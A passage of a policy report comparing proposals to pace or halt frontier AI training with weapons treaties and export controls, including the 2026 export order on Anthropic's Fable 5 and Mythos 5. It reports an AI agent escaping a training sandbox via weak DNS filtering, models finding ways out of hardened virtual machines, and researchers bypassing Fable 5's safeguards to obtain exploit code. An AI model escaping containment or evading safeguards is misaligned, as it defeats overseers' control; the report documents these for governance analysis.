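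One of his proposals concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn help build even better ones. After training a model significantly more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait before using that model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

During the wait, the company could still use older models to help train its next one, and could use as much compute as it liked. The proposal restricts one use of a finished model, whereas a general halt would stop the company from training the next model above the limit. The proposal also differs from an export control because it applies to how a company uses its own model internally.

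Checking compliance would require access to a company's daily work, because counting chips would not show which model had written the code for an experiment. Amodei separately proposes that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and those evaluators might be able to identify the model.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers need to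 stop.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the delays. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a company's models, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would postpone it by about two weeks. But Anthropic's six-week delay in starting one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime.

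These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They still illustrate why the draft agreement restricts research as well as training. A company that stopped its largest training runs but kept its researchers at work could make up much of the lost time when it resumed them.

Amodei's plan would also give the government the stronger power to block a training run inside a company if the run presented an unacceptable risk to the public. This would restrict the creation of models, but officials would apply it to particular runs, and other developers could continue training.

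### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has briefly halted some of its own training. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent working on a search task in one of its closed training environments found a way to reach a public chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the agent exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company's kill switch failed.

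OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and its other public services continued to work. The company decided to begin a new training run, with more measures to keep the model within its instructions, rather than restart the affected one. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also delayed the release of a newer version of Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks and had not met the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

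OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI strengthened its defences to resume this work. The company moved frontier training into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out. They found several, including new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines, simulated computers meant to confine a program. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

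The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities as signs of growing risk. Concern about a model's ability to attack computers has therefore already helped slow development, though at a single company.

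OpenAI's September pause shows that a developer can stop training frontier models while continuing to serve its customers, as the draft agreement would require. It is much weaker evidence about a halt between rival states, because OpenAI chose the condition for restarting and judged for itself when that condition was met. The pause was also short, so the company gave up little of its competitive position. Since it did not bind any competitor, no other party depended on knowing whether OpenAI had really stopped.

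### Cyber controls and a halt compared

The table compares the cyber controls with a halt along the lines of the 2025 draft agreement.

| | Cyber controls | Training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Act restricted | Exporting listed hacking tools and know-how without a licence | Training a model above the compute limit, and some AI research |
| Whom it binds | Companies and people who export | Member states and every developer under their authority, with pressure on non-members |
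| State exemption | A state may build, buy and use hacking tools itself | None for a state's own training above the limit |
| Observable event | A sale or transfer abroad, though electronic transfers are easy to miss | Large groups of chips and how their owners use them, but not a future model's abilities |
| Cost to the state's own capability | Little, apart from sales that its suppliers lose | The state gives up stronger models for its economy, armed forces and intelligence services, and the leading state loses its lead |

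## Which agreements have restricted the making of a weapon?

Several treaties forbid states from making a particular weapon, even for their own armed forces. Rules against creating a technology therefore have precedents outside AI. The table shows which acts each of five weapons agreements forbids.

| Agreement | Develop | Produce | Transfer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Banned | Banned | Banned | Not named, but members treat it as banned |
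| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Not named | Banned, except for five states | Banned | Not covered |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Only test explosions banned | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Not covered | Not covered | Banned | Banned |

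### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could go on developing and storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention closed that gap when it took effect in 1975. Its 189 members undertake never to "develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain" such weapons, according to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. They must also destroy any they have, or divert them to peaceful purposes, and stop anyone else from making them on their territory.

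The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, covering microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with equipment for delivering them in war. A government laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. The convention does not list research among the forbidden acts, so a state can study how a disease spreads. Whether a defensive project has turned into weapons development may depend on what its managers intend.

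The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members, which include Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation. Members began negotiating a system of inspections in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose secrets about its biological defences and drug companies.

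The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Shortly after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and expanded the weapons programme it had promised to end. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked at dozens of Biopreparat sites. The programme turned anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons.

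Other governments had some warning. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but independent scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites. The visits stopped a few years later, and the experts never got into the military laboratories.

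A state can accept a ban on making a weapon and, as the Soviet Union did, violate it for almost two decades if nobody has the right to inspect its facilities. There were no inspections, so the Soviet case isn't evidence that they would have failed. Inspecting for biological weapons would still be hard, as the case shows, because a factory can use the same vats to make vaccines or anthrax, much as a data centre can use the same chips to run an old AI model or train a new one.

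### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It also binds states' own programmes and adds an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and has only the types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine, which was used as a weapon in the First World War, now disinfects drinking water, so the negotiators could not simply ban making it.

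The convention also limits the quantity of the most dangerous substances, such as the nerve agent sarin. A member may make small amounts for research, medicine or protection, but its total stock may not exceed one tonne. This ceiling is the part of the convention most like a limit on training compute, because it applies even to a member with a good reason to want more. Factories that make less dangerous chemicals can produce as much as they like, though they may have to declare their output and admit inspectors.

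Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The inspectors had less success with weapons that governments concealed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but a joint UN and OPCW investigation found that its government was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

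### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans only states without nuclear weapons from making them. These states undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, according to the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give the weapons to anyone or help other states make them, but they may keep making their own. In return, they promise only to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

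The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the making of nuclear weapons but recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member may build centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations, although the same machines, run for longer, can enrich it for a bomb. Non-nuclear-weapon states must therefore let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept these checks.

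Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then wrote a stronger inspection agreement, but signing it is voluntary. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Even so, nearly every other country has kept its promise not to build them.

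The treaty is a precedent for a lasting restriction on making something, but it is a poor precedent for asking the leading states to stop. By contrast, the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would bind the United States and China along with everyone else.

### The nuclear test bans

A ban on testing prohibits one step in making a weapon. It binds the nuclear powers too, which the NPT's manufacturing ban does not.

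In 1962 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). They settled for a treaty banning the tests that other countries could detect more easily. Hansard (1963), the record of Britain's Parliament, reproduces the treaty's first article, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The article allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border. All the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

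The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the exception. Its members would not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in the words reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The phrase "any other nuclear explosion" matters for AI because it bans an act whatever its purpose. Soviet engineers had set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian projects such as digging reservoirs and putting out gas fires, and China wanted to keep that option. According to *Article I*, the US government's analysis of this part of the treaty, the negotiators banned peaceful explosions as well because any nuclear explosion can teach its makers something of military value. As a concession to China, a later conference could consider allowing peaceful explosions, but only by consensus.

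The treaty bans almost nothing else. The same analysis lists the "design, development, production, and remanufacture of nuclear weapons" among the activities the United States considers lawful if they involve no nuclear explosion. Negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test because they thought it would be too hard to define and too costly to verify. Weapons scientists may run computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, in which they compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

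The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has 188 signatures but has never taken effect, because nine states that must ratify it have not, including the United States, Russia and China. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes them as more effective than the negotiators expected, though very small explosions might escape them. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

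That weakness is now the subject of a dispute. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small test in June 2020, though the seismic data are inconclusive. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing, and has accused Russia as well as China. Both countries deny it, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Still, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, and none of the three had signed it.

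### Blinding lasers

States sometimes consider a ban on production and settle for less. In 1995 governments met in Vienna to negotiate a protocol on lasers that permanently blind soldiers. The draft had the word "produce" in square brackets because they had not agreed on it. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that a ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive.

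The final protocol bans only the use and transfer of the weapon. Austria had pressed for the ban on transfer, arguing that a member might otherwise supply the weapon to a non-member that would use it. The protocol has no inspectors and does not cover research. It also exempts the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide weapons, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

Two weapons were close to sale when the talks began. A Chinese company, Norinco, had advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In October 1995, as the negotiators were finishing the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the army to cancel its laser.

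A rule that never mentions development can therefore still discourage it, because an army has little reason to pay for a weapon that it may neither use nor sell. The cyber controls discourage development less, because they restrict exports but not use, and a state's own agencies are still willing to buy the tools.

### Proposals to ban hacking tools

Russia proposed restrictions on making cyber weapons 15 years before the Wassenaar members adopted their controls on exporting cyber tools. In September 1998 its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent the UN Secretary-General a draft resolution on information security. He warned of a new arms race in weapons whose effects might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The draft raised the possibility of an international ban on developing, producing and using particularly dangerous "information weapons".

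The General Assembly adopted a milder resolution that December, without the ban. It invited governments to comment on how to define the problem and whether they needed common principles. Russia argued for a ban again in its 1999 reply. The United States answered that it was too early to draw up broad principles, and preferred to concentrate on crime and terrorism.

Western governments had several reasons to resist a ban on information weapons. Russia's idea of an information weapon included psychological manipulation of a population as well as malicious code, and banning such manipulation could have given governments an excuse for censorship. The United States also led the world in computing, so it would have given up more than Russia.

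Even a sincere attempt would have faced practical problems. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* collects the main objections to treating cyber tools like conventional arms. Many cyber tools become weapons only when someone uses them in a particular way. A government that let inspectors count its tools could also reveal its capabilities and the gaps in its defences. Unlike a nuclear warhead, an exploit could become useless once inspected, because a rival that has seen it can fix the flaw it relies on.

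The UN talks that grew out of Russia's initiative produced voluntary norms. One of them, from 2015, is that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but it does not restrict states from making their own.

In February 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a narrower proposal in published remarks on the Pegasus spyware. He concluded that the most effective protection would be a ban on developing and deploying spyware with Pegasus's capabilities in the EU. Unlike traditional wiretapping, he argued, Pegasus could give an attacker complete access to a phone without its owner doing anything. He thought governments could rarely justify such a severe intrusion as proportionate.

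The proposed ban would have restricted the making of all spyware as powerful as Pegasus, including by governments' own suppliers. But the Supervisor can only advise on legislation, and the EU did not adopt the ban. In the remarks, the Supervisor accepted that states might still use some of Pegasus's features in exceptional cases, such as an imminent terrorist attack, and listed safeguards for that use. The ban would have taken a tool away from the police and intelligence services of the states that had to approve it.

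### When making a hacking tool is a crime

Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that many countries already treat writing malware, as well as distributing it, as a crime, though few regulate exploits or the software flaws they use.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, helped to spread laws against making hacking tools. Its article on the "misuse of devices" requires members to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into computers. The offence covers only people who act "without right" and intend the program to be used for such an offence. The article expressly protects authorised testing and work to defend computer systems.

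Suppose a programmer in Milan writes a tool that gets past a company's defences. She commits no crime under this article if the company hired her to test its security, but if she writes the same code for a gang that plans to extort money from the company, she may have committed a crime even before sending it to anyone. An export control would not apply in either case, because the tool never leaves Italy. An intelligence officer who writes such a tool under lawful authority is not acting "without right", so the article does not stop the state from making its own.

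Members may also opt out of most of the article, including the part on production, but they must make it a crime to sell or distribute stolen passwords and access codes. So even here, governments insisted more firmly on restricting distribution than on restricting production.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a similar article that also requires criminal intent. Russia campaigned for that convention, but it contains nothing like the ban on information weapons that Russia proposed in the 1990s. Neither convention uses inspectors. Police investigate suspects, usually after an attack or a tip. That may be enough to punish some criminals, but a government could not learn this way what another government was building.

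### Has any treaty banned a general-purpose technology?

AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, one that people use throughout the economy, like electricity or computing. None of the agreements above bans creating such a technology. They forbid particular weapons or hostile purposes and leave biology, the chemical industry, nuclear power, lasers and software legal.

The nearest historical case is probably the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919 after the First World War. It forbade anyone in Germany to manufacture aircraft or aircraft engines, civilian ones included, for six months after it took effect. The Allies prolonged the ban until 1922 and then limited the speed, altitude and load of German aircraft until 1926. German companies responded by building aircraft abroad, Junkers near Moscow and Dornier in Italy. The Allies kept their own aircraft industries,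 so the case provides little evidence about whether rivals would agree to restrain themselves.

A more successful example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in many products, including refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and the rule covered civilian factories in every member state. It worked well partly because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same jobs, whereas AI developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The protocol shows that states can agree to stop making a valuable commercial product, though giving up a family of chemicals is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up progress in a general-purpose technology.

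Governments have seldom had a reason to attempt anything like a training halt, so the lack of a close precedent doesn't prove that one is impossible. It does mean that the drafters of a halt could not simply copy the biological or chemical convention and substitute AI for the weapons. A treaty that banned training any AI model without a peaceful justification would not stop any developer, because every developer would have one. The same model might help a hospital diagnose patients and help an intruder break into the hospital's records, and its makers might not have intended the second ability or even known about it.

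A workable halt would therefore have to restrict training for any purpose, as the 1996 test ban does with nuclear explosions. States lost very little by giving up peaceful nuclear explosions, but a limit on training would deprive them of new models useful in medicine, science and industry. They would still have the models they had already trained, so a halt would be less drastic than a ban on AI.

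Drafters could try to stay closer to the arms treaties by banning only one dangerous product. The 2025 draft names such a product, artificial superintelligence, but relies on its compute cap because nobody can test a model before it exists. The cap would also stop training runs that would have produced only a better translator or tutor.

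## Can an export control limit development?

An export control can limit what people develop, even though its text covers only transfers. This is the best objection to sharply distinguishing transfer rules from creation rules, because it means experience with export controls might be more relevant to a training halt than the legal texts suggest.

Export controls have affected development by withholding something foreign developers need, by making it costly to build separate products for home and abroad, and by keeping foreign employees away from the technology they work on. The size of the effect depends on whose development it is.

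### Withholding chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan cannot simply take over the orders. American law does not limit the size of the models a Chinese company may train, but a company without enough chips cannot carry out a very large training run.

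The thresholds in the 2022 rule also influenced chip design. The rule restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer, made a version for China with slower connections, the H800. The Commerce Department restricted the H800 too in 2023. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

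For years Chinese developers could also rent time on chips they were not allowed to buy. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to let cloud companies report suspicious customers. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries could dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", as quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The Commerce Department went further on November 15 with an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, the rule should stop customers from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

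The new rule brings chip controls closer to a limit on training, because someone who rents chips can train a model on them without importing anything.

Some of the best evidence about the effect on Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek, which describes its work in unusual detail. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. That December DeepSeek released V3, a model trained in about two months on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software to cope with the slower connections and did much of the arithmetic at low precision to save time. A year later, in its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models, and attributed this to using less training compute.

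The controls therefore seem to have constrained DeepSeek without stopping it. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, in a training run that a halt would have prohibited. The run took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, over three times the upper limit in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence. It also used 128 times as many chips as the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

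The controls' overall effect on the pace of Chinese AI development is harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of AI models, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls. American companies had more money to spend, which would tend to widen it anyway. But Chinese buyers stockpiled chips before the rules took effect and smugglers brought in more, so the gap doesn't show what a well-enforced control could do.

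For Chinese developers, chip export controls work like a loose limit on AI development. They restrict how much training these developers can do, though the limit changes with the supply of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. American developers face no such limit, and may even find chips easier to buy when Chinese firms cannot bid for them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls on exporting encryption weakened software that Americans sold to each other. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when companies and university researchers began to develop it in public.

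The US government first tried to control cryptography research itself. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) recounts that the government wanted a power like the one it claimed over atomic energy, where information is secret from the moment someone produces it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that a committee of academics would recommend legal limits on research and publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily. Officials soon realised that export licences still let them influence which products people used, so controlling transfers gave them part of what they had sought by controlling research.

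The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security to quickly approve exports with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The government's own standard for unclassified data used 56 bits, which made it 65,000 times harder to break.

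American companies could lawfully sell much stronger encryption at home than they could export, but few did. Diffie and Landau explain that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Engineers had to build security into a product from the start and could not easily add it to a domestic version later. A company that made two versions also had to ensure that they worked together, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting the weaker one. Companies would have accepted these drawbacks if Americans had demanded better security, but most customers did not.

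Diffie helped to invent modern cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports. But in 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, agreed with them on the main point, though it had less reason to oppose the controls. The panel's sixteen experts, many of them former officials, found that export policy was hampering the use of strong encryption inside the United States.

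The controls depended on a few large companies selling finished products. In the 1990s volunteers around the world increasingly wrote and shared programs whose source code anyone could change, so a foreign programmer could add strong encryption to an American program exported without it. After the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, a grand jury investigated for more than a year, and the case was then dropped. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and the government didn't challenge the publication.

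The US government agreed in September 1999 to loosen its controls on exporting encryption, and under rules issued the following January, whether a product could be exported no longer depended much on the length of its key. But programmers never removed the weak 1990s export-grade encryption from many websites and browsers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force them to use it.

Export licences thus influenced what companies put into the products they sold at home, because a company could avoid a difficult licence by making its product weaker, and selling two versions was expensive. But the licences didn't prevent researchers from inventing strong encryption or Americans from using it.

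Suppliers seldom have that choice under the cyber controls. Software specially designed to control an implant needs a licence however crude it is. The network monitoring entry is an exception, because a supplier that removed relationship mapping from its product for all customers would no longer need a licence under that entry. The rule could therefore affect a product sold at home.

AI developers can make two versions of a product much more cheaply than the software companies of the 1990s could. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A developer facing export limits could therefore train one powerful model and restrict what foreign customers could do with it.

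### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

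Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They phrased their requests so that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. Every other model it tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

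Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The administration then turned to export law. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to obtain a licence before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which gave no reason for the restrictions.

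The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5. The company could provide the model to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, and to their foreign employees as well as its own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

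By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. As with encryption in the 1990s, a rule about foreigners had changed a product that Americans used at home. This time the rule changed the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic did not have to train a weaker model.

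### What the order stopped

The order stopped almost all use of two finished models for two weeks, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable for several more days. It did not restrict Anthropic's further training or apply to other developers. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Even if deployments had halted, developers could have continued to train models and use them internally.

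The order did not forbid the American government to use the models, but the shutdown interrupted its work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. An official quoted by the Economist's defence editor said that the agency's red teams, which attack government networks to test their defences, also lost access, because their permission came through Project Glasswing. Unlike a halt, the order was a rule about foreigners that cut off the government only as a side effect, and the government restored access for selected agencies within two weeks.

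The order came closest to restricting development in its treatment of Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards and, if it lasted, would make foreign talent very difficult to recruit. The exemption for employees came after two weeks, so the order probably had little effect on the next model. A permanent rule could seriously damage a company that relied on foreign researchers, though not one staffed by citizens and permanent residents.

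Officials can also use the threat of an export control to influence how a company releases its models. Under a voluntary arrangement in a June executive order, developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Discussing the arrangement at a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had already promised designated agencies earlier access to its future models.

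Such a threat might discourage training as well, because a company has less reason to pay to train a model it may be unable to sell. But AI companies also use their best models to help develop the next ones, so a developer might still find a model worth training even if it were barred from selling it.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* interprets the order as a contested safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong legal tool. On this interpretation, they wanted to stop the release of a model they considered unsafe, and restricted foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available. That would explain why an export rule became a domestic recall. It also suggests that American officials had no comparable power over training.

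### Is remote access an export?

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

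The department had often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes those letters as concerning particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner. On June 18 four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to request the evidence of a military intelligence risk and to ask whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said officials had not carried out an interagency review and did not need one.

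Whatever the procedure, the order could apply to ordinary users only if giving them access counted as an export. When someone abroad asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border, but the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as having access to a capability without possessing the technology.

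The department's past opinions count against treating access as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to Fable 5 because its developers worked in Canada, made a similar argument when it sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

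One argument on the other side is that a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing it to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than recovering source code, and Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have extracted abilities from its models on a large scale.

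Rozenshtein also considers whether some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. An answer that taught a foreign user how to develop intrusion software might fall under the cyber controls, just as an engineer's email could. But this would justify restricting only such answers, and most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking. It also would not make the whole model controlled technology. SIPRI points out that technology controls cover only what is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, a test that general-purpose algorithms would usually fail.

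The same dispute matters for spyware sold as a cloud service. A vendor could keep its control software on its own servers and give a foreign police force a login. Only the implant, which the control list leaves out, would go onto the suspect's phone. Under the Commerce Department's older opinions, an American vendor could argue that it had exported nothing. The reasoning of the June letter would require a licence for the login. The EU's broader definition of an export makes the vendor's argument harder, though the vendor might still claim that a customer who only sends instructions to a server never receives the software.

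If access counts as an export, governments can require licences for a much larger part of the software business. A rule that broad can even shut down a company's sales at home if the company cannot tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, as happened in June. But a company that trains a model and gives no foreigners access to it still needs no licence.

### China's draft list

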